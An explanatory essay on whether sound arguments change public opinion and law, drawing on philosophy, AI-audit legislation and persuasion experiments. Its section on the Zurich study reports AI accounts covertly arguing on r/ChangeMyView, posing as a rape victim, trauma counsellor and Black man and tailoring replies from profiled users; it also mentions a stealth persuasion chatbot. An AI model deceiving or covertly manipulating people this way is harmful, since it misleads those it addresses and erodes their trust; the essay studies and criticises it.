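# Whether good arguments change public opinion and policy

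## What it takes for an argument to change a mind or a law

Persuasion by argument is the attempt to change what people think or do by giving them reasons. Campaigners, scientists and politicians rely on it, and many assume that a sound case, put clearly to enough people, will eventually change public opinion and then the law. The assumption has a long history in philosophy. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates sets himself apart from the rhetorician, who aims only to persuade and flatter, and in the twentieth century Jürgen Habermas wrote of the "unforced force of the better argument". Whether good arguments have such force is largely an empirical question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), and psychologists and political scientists have tried to answer it with experiments and case studies.

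An argument here means a claim, called the conclusion, together with the reasons offered for it, called premises. A belief is what a person takes to be true, while an attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as a proposed law. Someone may believe that a technology is dangerous and still dislike every law that would restrict it. Public opinion is the spread of attitudes and beliefs across a population, which researchers usually estimate with surveys. Policy is what a government commits itself to do and then does, including statutes, regulations, budgets and the daily practice of the officials who apply them. A majority of voters can favour a measure for years without any legislature taking it up.

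### Three meanings of "argument quality"

Much confusion about whether good arguments work comes from the word "good".

Normative quality is how well an argument's reasons support its claim by standards of logic and evidence, regardless of how any audience reacts. By the strictest standard, that of deductive logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if the premises are also true. Political arguments rarely meet that standard. Most offer reasons that make a claim more likely, or draw an analogy. For example, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an American advocacy group, likens outside auditors of AI companies to financial accounting firms. An analogy is only as good as the likeness between the two cases in the respects that matter. Accountants and AI auditors both stand outside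 the company they examine, but their tools are less alike. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it "remains notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The analogy is therefore weaker support for the claim that outsiders' verdicts will be accurate than for the claim that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest.

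Perceived quality is how good an audience thinks an argument is, and researchers measure it by asking people to rate the argument. Persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion between people who encountered a message and similar people who did not. Estimating it well usually takes an experiment.

An argument can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) had 152 Americans rate 75-word arguments on political topics, some of them deliberately incoherent. One of these opens by claiming that abortions are safe and protect lives, then warns that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable, and concludes that abortion should remain legal. Participants rated the incoherent arguments below coherent ones but above arguments that rested on a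 well-known figure's endorsement. In a similar experiment for *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann used left-leaning and right-leaning versions of an incoherent argument, with essentially the same sentences in a different order and opposite conclusions. Both versions were poor by any normative standard, because the same sentences cannot support opposite conclusions. Even so, left-leaning participants rated the left-leaning version higher and right-leaning participants rated the right-leaning version higher, as Hedrih (2025) reported in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

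In the 2024 experiment, participants stated their beliefs before judging the arguments, so neither rating shows whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. A reader who already thinks it "extremely true" that abortion should be legal may give a supporting argument the highest mark, but it will not change her opinion because she has no room left to move. An opponent might call the same argument mediocre and still become slightly less sure of his view.

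Researchers have sometimes conflated these meanings too. A large body of work in psychology rests on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that people who think hard about a message respond to its arguments, while others rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's apparent expertise. To test it, experimenters needed strong and weak arguments. They counted an argument as strong if people who thought about it in a pretest had mostly favourable thoughts. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, objected that this defines a message by its effects, so someone who wants to write a persuasive message learns only that it should contain arguments people react well to, not how to find them. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, later examined the weak arguments used in such studies.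 Some mentioned consequences that did not matter to the participants, and others mentioned consequences the participants would not want, which effectively made them counterarguments. So when strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones in these experiments, better reasoning is not necessarily the cause.

### The links from an argument to a law

Suppose an advocate asks a state legislator to support a law requiring independent testing of powerful AI systems. He argues that a company testing its own product has a conflict of interest, and that outsiders would bring expertise and points of view the company lacks. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives much the same reasons for what it calls third-party assessment. Many things have to happen in sequence for this argument to lead to safer AI systems.

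Psychologists have long described persuasion as a sequence. A common older scheme, summarised by Chaiken (1980), separates receiving a message (attending to it and understanding it) from yielding to it. According to The Communication Initiative, a network for international development communicators, William McGuire extended the sequence to twelve steps, from exposure to behaviour, each of which depends on success at all the earlier ones. McGuire's steps concern a single person, whereas a law also requires steps within institutions. For an advocate's purposes, eight links are enough to describe the whole sequence: exposure, understanding, belief, salience, public position, vote, enactment and enforcement.

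The argument must first reach the legislator. If an assistant files the advocate's memo without showing it to her, its merits make no difference. Even if she reads it, she may misunderstand it. She might take "independent testing" to mean a check for software bugs, or a review of whether chatbots lean left or right, and agree to something the advocate never proposed.

The legislator may understand the argument perfectly and still not believe it, perhaps because she thinks the companies already test well enough. She may also have a good reason for doubt. If nobody can yet build reliable tests, a legal duty to run them could produce false reassurance. An advocate who can't answer that objection has lost at this link on the merits.

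Salience, the attention and priority people give an issue, is the link that advocates most easily overlook, because it looks like belief. The legislator may agree entirely that outsiders should test AI systems and still put the matter fortieth on her list, behind housing and a hospital closure in her district. Voters also differ in how much they care, but a survey on whether people favour mandatory testing counts a yes the same whether it comes from someone who would switch parties over the issue or someone who had never thought about it before being asked.

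Pollsters use other questions to measure salience. The usual one asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. Another asks how much a given policy opinion matters to them personally. Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, notes a criticism of the first question, which is that it may confuse how important an issue is with how bad people think things are at the moment. A voter could care a great deal about clean water but never mention it while the local supply is clean. Even so, the answers give a rough idea of how few people can put an issue first, even when most agree on it. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, from Washington University in St. Louis, draws on surveys in which respondents mentioned "inflation" more often than any other term, yet only 6.1 to 7.5 percent mentioned it. Immigration,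 crime, healthcare and climate change each drew about 1 to 3 percent.

A legislator who believes the argument and cares about it may still keep quiet. Taking a public position exposes her to pressure from party leaders, donors and employers in her district, and her willingness depends partly on who has already spoken. The politics of AI testing shifted in this respect in 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, had broken with other technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Neither event improved the advocate's reasoning, but a legislator who hesitates to cross a whole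 industry may be less worried about crossing a divided one.

Legislators vote on bills, which bundle many proposals together. In June 2026 members of the US Congress released a 269-page bipartisan bill that would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Someone who fully accepted the case for audits could still oppose the bill in good conscience because of its other provisions, such as the freeze on state laws.

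A proposal can also fail after winning a vote in one chamber. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a bill at that stage. On July 8 the state's House passed an economic development bill by 148 votes to 2, with nothing in it about advanced AI. On July 24 the Senate passed its own version, which required independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Since July 30 the bill has been before a conference committee, a small group from both chambers that tries to agree on a single text. The senator who sponsored the AI provisions is one of its six members. In early December talks were continuing, and the House's chief budget writer said lawmakers might not finish all twelve of the bills then in conference. If the two chambers do not pass a common text by January 5, 2027, the bill lapses. The advocates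 of testing had by then persuaded the Senate, or at least won its votes, but the outcome depended on negotiations over a bill mostly about other things.

Enforcement is the last step, and it depends partly on the wording of the law. An amendment in the Massachusetts Legislature, *Senate No. 3224*, would require large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with another section of the same law. An auditor could find that a company had followed every required procedure without learning much about whether its model was safe. A law could instead require tests for dangerous abilities, but according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. Officials also need staff, money and access to the models. Without them, an advocate could succeed at every earlier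 step and still not change how companies build or release AI systems.

### How the links multiply

The first six links, from exposure to the vote, all concern the one legislator. Suppose each holds with a probability of 0.7, which most advocates would consider good odds. The probability that all six hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 percent. Adding enactment and enforcement at the same odds brings it down to about 6 percent. The figures also put a limit on what better reasoning can achieve. If the advocate found an argument so strong that belief became certain, and the other five links stayed as they were, the chance of winning her vote would rise from 12 percent to 17.

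This calculation simplifies by treating the links as independent. In real legislatures, the same people tend to pass several links. If half of all legislators are sympathetic and pass each link with probability 0.9, while the other half are wary and pass each with probability 0.5, the average at every link is still 0.7, but a legislator picked at random has a (0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶) ÷ 2, or about 27 percent, chance of passing all six. Dependence can also work against the advocate, as when a legislator's public support alerts opponents, who then organise to kill the bill. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should carry over to real cases, where several likely steps can add up to an unlikely result.

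Legislators can also pass a bill without being persuaded by the argument for it. A legislator may vote for an AI testing bill because her party leader asked her to, or in exchange for a colleague's vote on a road, without believing the argument or even hearing it. The passage of a bill is therefore weak evidence that the argument for it persuaded anyone, and a bill's failure is weak evidence that the argument was bad.

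Do arguments with better logic and evidence produce more change? And when an argument changes people's views, does that mean they were reasoned with, in the sense that their objections could also have changed the speaker's view?

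## Being persuaded by reasons and being reasoned with

People are persuaded by reasons when they change their view because of the considerations a speaker offers, whatever the speaker's aim or attitude. They are reasoned with when the speaker treats them as partners in an exchange, answering their questions and taking their objections seriously enough that the speaker's own view could change. The two often happen together, as when a woman talks a friend out of a bad investment and drops one of her own arguments along the way. An experiment can measure persuasion because it is a change in the listener's mind, but a survey of the listener's opinions before and after will not detect whether the listener was reasoned with, since that depends on how the speaker treated them.

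### Strawson on pretending to reason

The philosopher P. F. Strawson drew a version of this distinction in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), a lecture on moral responsibility. He began with how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to what Strawson called the participant attitude, the stance of someone in a relationship with another person. Someone who takes the objective attitude sees the other person as a case for treatment or policy, "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thought it natural to see a very young child or a deranged adult this way. He held that you can fight or even negotiate with a person you view wholly objectively, but can only pretend to reason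 with him.

Ross (2008), in *Rationality and the Reactive Attitudes*, explains why Strawson grouped reasoning with quarrelling, although reasoning may seem detached and quarrelling involved. When two people reason about a disputed question, each has claimed to speak truly, and a false claim that nobody challenges may come to be accepted as true. Each therefore challenges the other's mistakes because they are mistakes. A speaker who regards the listener's view as an obstacle to his plans will correct her errors when that helps him, but not when they favour his side.

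Strawson did not condemn the objective attitude. He noted that people can also take it towards normal adults, for example "as an aid to policy", and that both attitudes can coexist in the same situation, although he doubted that anyone could keep up the objective one for long. The philosopher Tamler Sommers has since argued that living with it permanently would be more acceptable than Strawson feared. For an advocate, the important point is that only a wholly objective attitude rules out reasoning with someone. A campaign manager who studies voters as percentages can later reason with one of them, provided that what the voter says could change what the manager thinks.

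### Habermas on reaching understanding

Jürgen Habermas, in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), drew the contrast in terms of speakers' aims. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding that each can accept on its merits. In strategic action, a person tries to bring about a result and treats other people's responses as means or obstacles to it. According to Habermas, anyone who seriously asserts something to another person implicitly claims that it is true, that it is appropriate under their shared norms, and that she means it. She also becomes obliged to give reasons if the listener questions any of these claims.

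Strategic action can be open, as when a union threatens to strike and the employer knows it is being pressured. For Habermas, manipulation is a concealed kind of strategic action, in which one party pursues a result while letting the other believe that both are trying to reach an understanding.

A listener can't easily tell from the wording alone whether a speaker is reasoning with her or only trying to persuade her. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) had three older language models, including GPT-3.5, reply to posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase in the study's title. Among human replies that had changed a poster's mind, trust was the second rarest of the nine social signals studied. Paid raters nevertheless judged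 the model's reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83 percent of cases. The prompt had asked for one attempt at changing the poster's view, so the models used phrases of mutual understanding where no exchange could follow.

### Tsai on reasons nobody asked for

A speaker can be sincere, accurate and open to correction and still treat the listener badly. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker is motivated by distrust in the listener's agency, conveys that distrust and intrudes on a matter that is hers to settle. Suppose a woman is considering a job abroad and has told her brother she wants to think it over alone. Every morning he sends her a well-sourced list of the risks because he doubts she will think of them herself. The lists may be accurate, and he may gladly correct any errors.

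Philosophers disagree about what makes such cases wrong. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, accepts that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but holds that the wrong lies in acting against the other person's will. On this view, the persuasion is wrong because the sister asked to be left alone. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is because it interferes in someone's inquiry for the good of that inquiry.

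Keeping quiet can be paternalistic too. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley argues that people have a prima facie duty not to give up on persuading others merely because they distrust their capacity to engage with moral reasons. An advocate who sends his arguments to economists and slogans to everyone else, because he assumes the others couldn't follow the arguments, would be open to this complaint.

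### Four combinations

A person can be persuaded by reasons or not, and reasoned with or not. The examples below are invented.

| | Reasoned with | Not reasoned with |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuaded by reasons** | A legislator asks whether tests of AI systems are reliable. The advocate admits that some are not and drops them from his proposal. She then supports the narrower version because his reasons convince her. | A campaign tries twenty sound reasons on survey panels and mails out the one that scores best, without caring whether it is the real reason for the policy. A reader checks it, finds it sound and changes her mind. |
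| **Not persuaded by reasons** | Two colleagues argue about assisted dying for an evening. Each answers the other's questions and gives up a weak point, but neither changes sides. | A recorded telephone call repeats a slogan to a voter, who hangs up. |

The reader of the mailed letter may have made no mistake. The reason is sound, she checked it, and her new belief may be better supported than her old one. But the campaign is not reasoning with her, because if she wrote back with a strong objection, it would treat her letter at most as information about how well the message was working.

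Testing messages is still compatible with reasoning. An advocate with ten reasons may use a survey to find out which ones people understand most easily, much as a teacher learns which explanation works. The problem in the example comes from choosing the reason only because it tested well. An opinion survey can also overlook reasoning that did take place, since it would record the colleagues' evening of argument about assisted dying as a failure.

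### Questions a listener can ask

Strawson and Habermas describe attitudes and aims, which a listener cannot observe directly. Their accounts do suggest what to look for.

One sign that a speaker is reasoning with someone is that she thinks the reasons she gives support her claim. They need not be the reasons that first convinced her. A secular campaigner can argue from the Bible to a churchgoer if she says openly that she is starting from his beliefs, not hers. A barrister may argue a case she does not believe, because everyone in court knows her role. In other settings, a listener can ask, "If this reason turned out to be false, would you still want the law?" A speaker who says yes owes the listener her other reasons.

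One test of whether speakers are reasoning with their audience is whether they answer questions. This test follows from the obligation that Habermas attached to assertion. Saying "I don't know" counts as an answer, but returning to a prepared line does not.

The listener also needs to know who is speaking and why, because concealment separates manipulation from open bargaining. Hidden persuasion is not always stronger than open persuasion, though advocates sometimes fear that disclosure will reduce their influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly argued about universal basic income for eight weeks shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

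Listeners find it hardest to judge whether a speaker is open to correction. A speaker who keeps her position may be closed-minded or have heard only weak objections. Listeners can ask what evidence would change her mind and look for claims she has withdrawn.

These four questions are incomplete. In the example of the sister with the job offer, her brother could pass all four and she would still be entitled to tell him to stop.

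### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An experiment on r/ChangeMyView provides a real case for testing the distinction. People who post an opinion there can award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view, even partly. In one discussion, the poster claimed that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. A critic called this misplaced market thinking, and the poster objected that the military already pays extra for scarce skills. Much of the persuading happened after this objection, when the critic replied that the comparison did not apply to teaching and proposed raising every teacher's pay instead. The poster agreed and awarded a delta.

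Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich joined such discussions using AI accounts that they did not identify as AI. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier contributions. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote sixteen candidate replies, and an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament. The account posted the winner after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful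 or unethical content.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, of which the researchers analysed 478 after discarding posts that users later deleted. Personalised replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and community-aligned ones 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human replies. The draft described this persuasiveness as beyond all known human benchmarks, but the design doesn't support that claim, because the researchers assigned posts at random only among the AI conditions. The human figure comes from whoever chose to reply, including people who dashed off a sentence. Users also award deltas publicly and on the spot, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted. The personalised and generic results were too close to tell apart, so profiling users, one of the things they resented most, had no clear benefit even for persuasion.

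The forum's moderators made the experiment public on April 26, 2025. Their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), listed some of the identities that the accounts had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that one account wrote "as a Black man" about racism and another described what it had supposedly seen while working at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9 percent claimed some identity and 64.7 percent appealed to first-hand experience.

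Nobody was offering their own reasons in these comments. The system argued against whatever the poster believed, and the procedure did not require anyone to agree with the reply that won the tournament. Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads, which suggests that the accounts seldom returned to a thread to answer an objection. The researchers disclosed neither the AI nor the experiment to the people they were addressing. A poster's rebuttal could not have corrected anyone, because the study counted it only as the absence of a delta.

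Many users had nonetheless received arguments of reasonable quality. The reporter who wrote The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) read dozens of the comments and nodded along to several. The objections were mostly about the experiment's conduct and effects rather than the quality of the arguments. The moderators wrote that "people do not come here to discuss their views with AI", and that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also complained that the researchers had profiled users and had switched, without a new ethics review, from the "values based arguments" that the university's ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether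 people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) added that the accounts had wronged the groups they impersonated by misrepresenting them.

The invented identities did a separate harm. A poster who gives weight to a survivor's account treats it as evidence, and these accounts were made up. Anyone who changed his mind because of one relied on a false premise, so he was worse off even if we consider only the reasons that persuaded him. But more than half of the comments claimed no identity, and some of those may have contained good arguments. A poster who received one of these could complain only that she had offered her opinion for discussion, and perhaps spent an hour writing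 a reply, when there was nobody at the other end who could be convinced by it.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study on the grounds that posters there ask to have their views challenged, that a person had reviewed every comment, and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. They said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, because they wanted to know how people respond to undisclosed AI accounts. The university's ethics commission had advised them beforehand to inform participants as much as possible, but its advice was not binding. Afterwards it issued the principal investigator a formal warning, but maintained that the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the researchers eventually decided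 not to publish.

The point about disclosure has some support. In *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), researchers posted comments on YouTube from an account that described itself as an AI agent. Some users replied in agreement, but one answered "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not engage further. Announcing the AI changes how people respond, but this also shows that the speaker's identity matters to some listeners, which is a reason to tell them. The argument from invitation is weaker. Posters had invited challenges in a forum whose rules barred undisclosed AI, so the invitation did not extend to the undisclosed AI accounts. Even if the knowledge gained was worth the deception, that would justify the experiment but would not mean that anyone had been reasoned with.

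### Whether only the truth of the belief matters

One reader of Retraction Watch asked why it should matter whether an AI wrote a comment, given that its effect comes from the words. Philosophers could go further and say that a sound argument has served its purpose if it leads someone to a true belief, whatever the author's motives, just as a mathematical proof is no worse if a cynic wrote it.

The proof is a special case, because a competent reader can check every step. Political arguments rest on facts that most listeners take on trust and on evidence that the speaker has selected, so how the speaker selected it bears on whether the resulting belief is likely to be true. If a campaign can always find three reasons that sound convincing, whether its claim is true or false, then the fact that it found three is no evidence for the claim, although the reasons themselves may be. Now suppose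 that another speaker abandons claims that do not survive objections, so that she would still be defending a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3. A listener who began at even odds and learns that she still defends the claim should raise his probability to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 percent, before he has examined her reasons. The numbers are invented, but any speaker who is more likely to give up false claims than true ones provides some evidence for a claim by continuing to defend it.

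The Zurich system had no such tendency. If one user had posted that rent control works and another that it fails, the system would have produced a challenge to each. Human members also had to challenge the posts they answered, but they could choose which posts to answer. *Why reason isn’t just another form of thought-control* (2007) argues that rational persuasion differs from peer pressure or brainwashing because it is sensitive to the truth, but concedes that a seductive fallacy can also change minds. A process that selects replies for their persuasive power will keep the fallacy whenever it is more persuasive than the sound argument.

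The objection is partly right. A reader who has checked an anonymous pamphlet and found it sound is justified in believing its conclusion, even if she later learns that its author was insincere. An honest exchange also doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, since two sincere people can mislead each other. But the objection assumes that true beliefs are all that people want from argument. The r/ChangeMyView member who wrote a long reply to a machine wanted someone to consider it, and improving her own beliefs would not have given her that.

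### Whether mass politics can be a two-way exchange

A candidate would need more than 400 years of full-time work to spend ten minutes reasoning with each of five million voters. If respecting people required reasoning with each of them individually, every election campaign and newspaper column would be disrespectful. Nobody could meet that standard, so it can't help candidates decide how to campaign.

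The best reply is that a speaker can be answerable to an audience without talking with each member. A candidate can put her name to her arguments, say who pays for her leaflets, take questions from journalists and opponents, and publicly withdraw a claim that proves false. A voter who never speaks to her still benefits when someone else raises his objection and he hears the answer. This works less well for people whose objections no journalist or opponent shares, and it depends on questioners willing to press her.

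Organised discussion among a sample of the public can fill some of the gap. In a deliberative poll, a representative group receives balanced information, discusses an issue and answers the same survey before and after. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* uses opinion changes in four such polls, with a total of 2,460 participants, as a benchmark for judging the influence of AI chatbots. It assumes that most of those changes came from information, reflection and discussion. An advocate could similarly check whether his message moves people in the direction they take after hearing both sides. Most citizens would still not have taken part in the discussion, so only the sample would have been reasoned with.

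The objection therefore shows that a campaign doesn't have to answer every listener personally. It doesn't excuse campaigners from believing the reasons they give, disclosing who is behind the campaign or correcting their mistakes, because none of these takes more time as the audience grows. Campaigners who would keep printing a leaflet after learning that its main reason was false would treat a single reader the same way.

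## Measuring whether an argument moved opinion

Researchers can't observe both what a person thinks after encountering an argument and what that person would have thought without it. Comparing public opinion before and after a campaign is a poor substitute, because the news, the economy and rival campaigns change too. Asking people to rate the argument isn't enough either, because making a message more likeable does not necessarily change attitudes, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes. Researchers therefore compare groups of people that differ only by chance.

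### How a survey experiment works

Suppose the advocate of independent AI testing wants to know whether his argument about conflicts of interest persuades the public. He recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns each to one of two groups. The treatment group reads the argument, while the control group reads a placebo, a text of similar length on an unrelated subject. Everyone then answers an outcome question, such as how strongly they support a testing law on a scale from 0 to 100. A month later he asks both groups again to see how much of any difference between them remains.

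Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, income and traits that nobody measured. If their average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the argument is the likely cause.

Say the treatment group averages 54 and the control group 50, so the estimated effect is 4 points. People's answers vary widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 25 points. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically stray by luck of the draw, is

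√(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000) ≈ 1.12 points.

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1.8 to 6.2 points. If the advocate repeated the experiment many times, about 95 percent of the intervals he calculated this way would contain the true effect. He can be fairly confident that the argument has some effect, but the true effect could be less than half his estimate or about one and a half times it.

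The 4-point effect applies to people who have just read the argument. If the argument reaches a tenth of the public and 40 percent of the effect lasts, average opinion moves by 4 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.16 points, which is too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

Comparing two arguments takes far more people than testing one, because the difference between them is usually smaller than the effect of either. Researchers commonly want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For a difference of 1 point, the number of people needed in each group is

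2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 1² ≈ 9,800.

Asking people about their views beforehand can reduce the number of people a study needs. If earlier answers account for three quarters of the variation in later ones, about 2,450 people per group are enough.

### Counting the people who could still be persuaded

An average effect of a few points can mean different things depending on how many people received the message and how many already agreed with it. Economists often adjust for both. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, the persuasion rate is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already going to do what it asks:

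f = 100 × (yT − yC) ÷ [(eT − eC) × (1 − y0)]

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action the message promotes, eT and eC are the shares who receive the message, and y0 is the share who would have taken the action without any message. When researchers cannot observe y0, they usually use yC instead.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow work through a 1920s experiment in which Harold Gosnell gave 3,000 people a card reminding them to register to vote and gave no card to another 2,700. Of the people with cards, 42 percent registered, compared with 33 percent of the others. Assuming that everyone in the first group received the card and nobody in the second did, the persuasion rate is 100 × (0.42 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 13.4 percent.

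The persuasion rate can be high even when the overall change is small. Suppose a campaign's letters raise turnout in the treatment group by 1 percentage point, but only 10 percent of the group receive one, and 80 percent would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then 100 × 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow derive the formula by assuming that people receive the message at random and that the persuasion rate is the same for everyone. People who open political mail probably differ from people who throw it away, so a rate calculated from the first group may not hold for the second. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a later analysis of the measure, concludes that the formula often overstates the true rate.

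### What advertisements and campaign contact achieve

Most of the large experiments on political persuasion concern candidates, because campaigns have money and want to know how well their spending works. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 real advertisements, run with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks, a new sample watched campaign advertisements or, as a placebo, a car insurance commercial. The average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability 0.049 points in the intended direction on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points out of 100. It moved intended votes by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

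The same series shows the danger of relying on a single test. Across all 59 experiments, the results varied little more than chance would explain. But if journals had published only the statistically significant results on favourability, readers would have seen one advertisement backfire by nearly half a point in May, another succeed by more than half a point in October, and two more backfire that month. Theorists might then have tried to explain why the May advertisement failed.

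Campaigns' own tests give slightly larger averages. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from Swayable, a testing company. The experiments covered 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the complete archive, so no campaign could withhold its failures. The average advertisement raised support by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The true effects of individual advertisements typically differed from the average by about half its size. In the presidential race, a good advertisement might therefore raise support by 1.1 points instead of 0.8.

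Such differences could decide a close election if a campaign shows the better advertisement to millions of people. Coppock and colleagues also note that they measured the effect of one extra advertisement during a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, so their results don't show the effect of the whole campaign.

Field experiments, which test messages in real political life, have found even less movement close to an election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field studies of letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements with nine new ones. The average effect in the earlier studies depends heavily on the type of election and on when researchers measured it.

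| Campaign contact | Average effect (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of election day | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

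An effect of 0.13 points means that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800. The nine new studies, all on doorstep conversations, also averaged zero. Kalla and Broockman suggest that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care about and can follow their party. But campaigns had a clear effect on ballot measures, where people vote directly on a proposed law with no party label beside it. The ballot measure result is probably more relevant to someone arguing for a policy, at least until the parties take sides.

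Ordinary people's arguments can seem much more persuasive than advertisements, partly because of how researchers count success. In Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?*, more than 400 people wrote arguments on immigration, climate and transgender rights for readers who disagreed with them. Over 3,000 readers rated their opinions from 0 to 10, read an argument against their own view and then rated their opinions again. Another 500 answered twice without reading an argument. About 30 percent of the attempts succeeded, and about 11 percent of readers moved the other way.

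The average effect can be small even when the success rate is 30 percent. If the 30 percent who moved towards the arguments and the 11 percent who moved away had each moved by two points, the average change would be 0.3 × 2 − 0.11 × 2 = 0.38 points, or 3.8 on a 100-point scale. The researchers could not distinguish the 11 percent from measurement error, because people often give slightly different answers to the same question. Measurement error may also explain some of the movement towards the arguments.

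### Why advocates should distrust their own predictions

People who work on an issue for years tend to develop a sense of which arguments work. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that sense is accurate. The researchers collected 172 messages that campaigners and politicians had used on 21 issues. One, from the Marijuana Policy Project, argued for legal cannabis by citing a poll in which 66 percent of Americans supported it. The researchers measured the messages' effects in a survey experiment with 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages had worked.

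Political practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The public expected larger effects than the practitioners did, but once the researchers corrected for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue helped. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the practitioners' poor results, since 91 percent of them were directly involved in developing messages.

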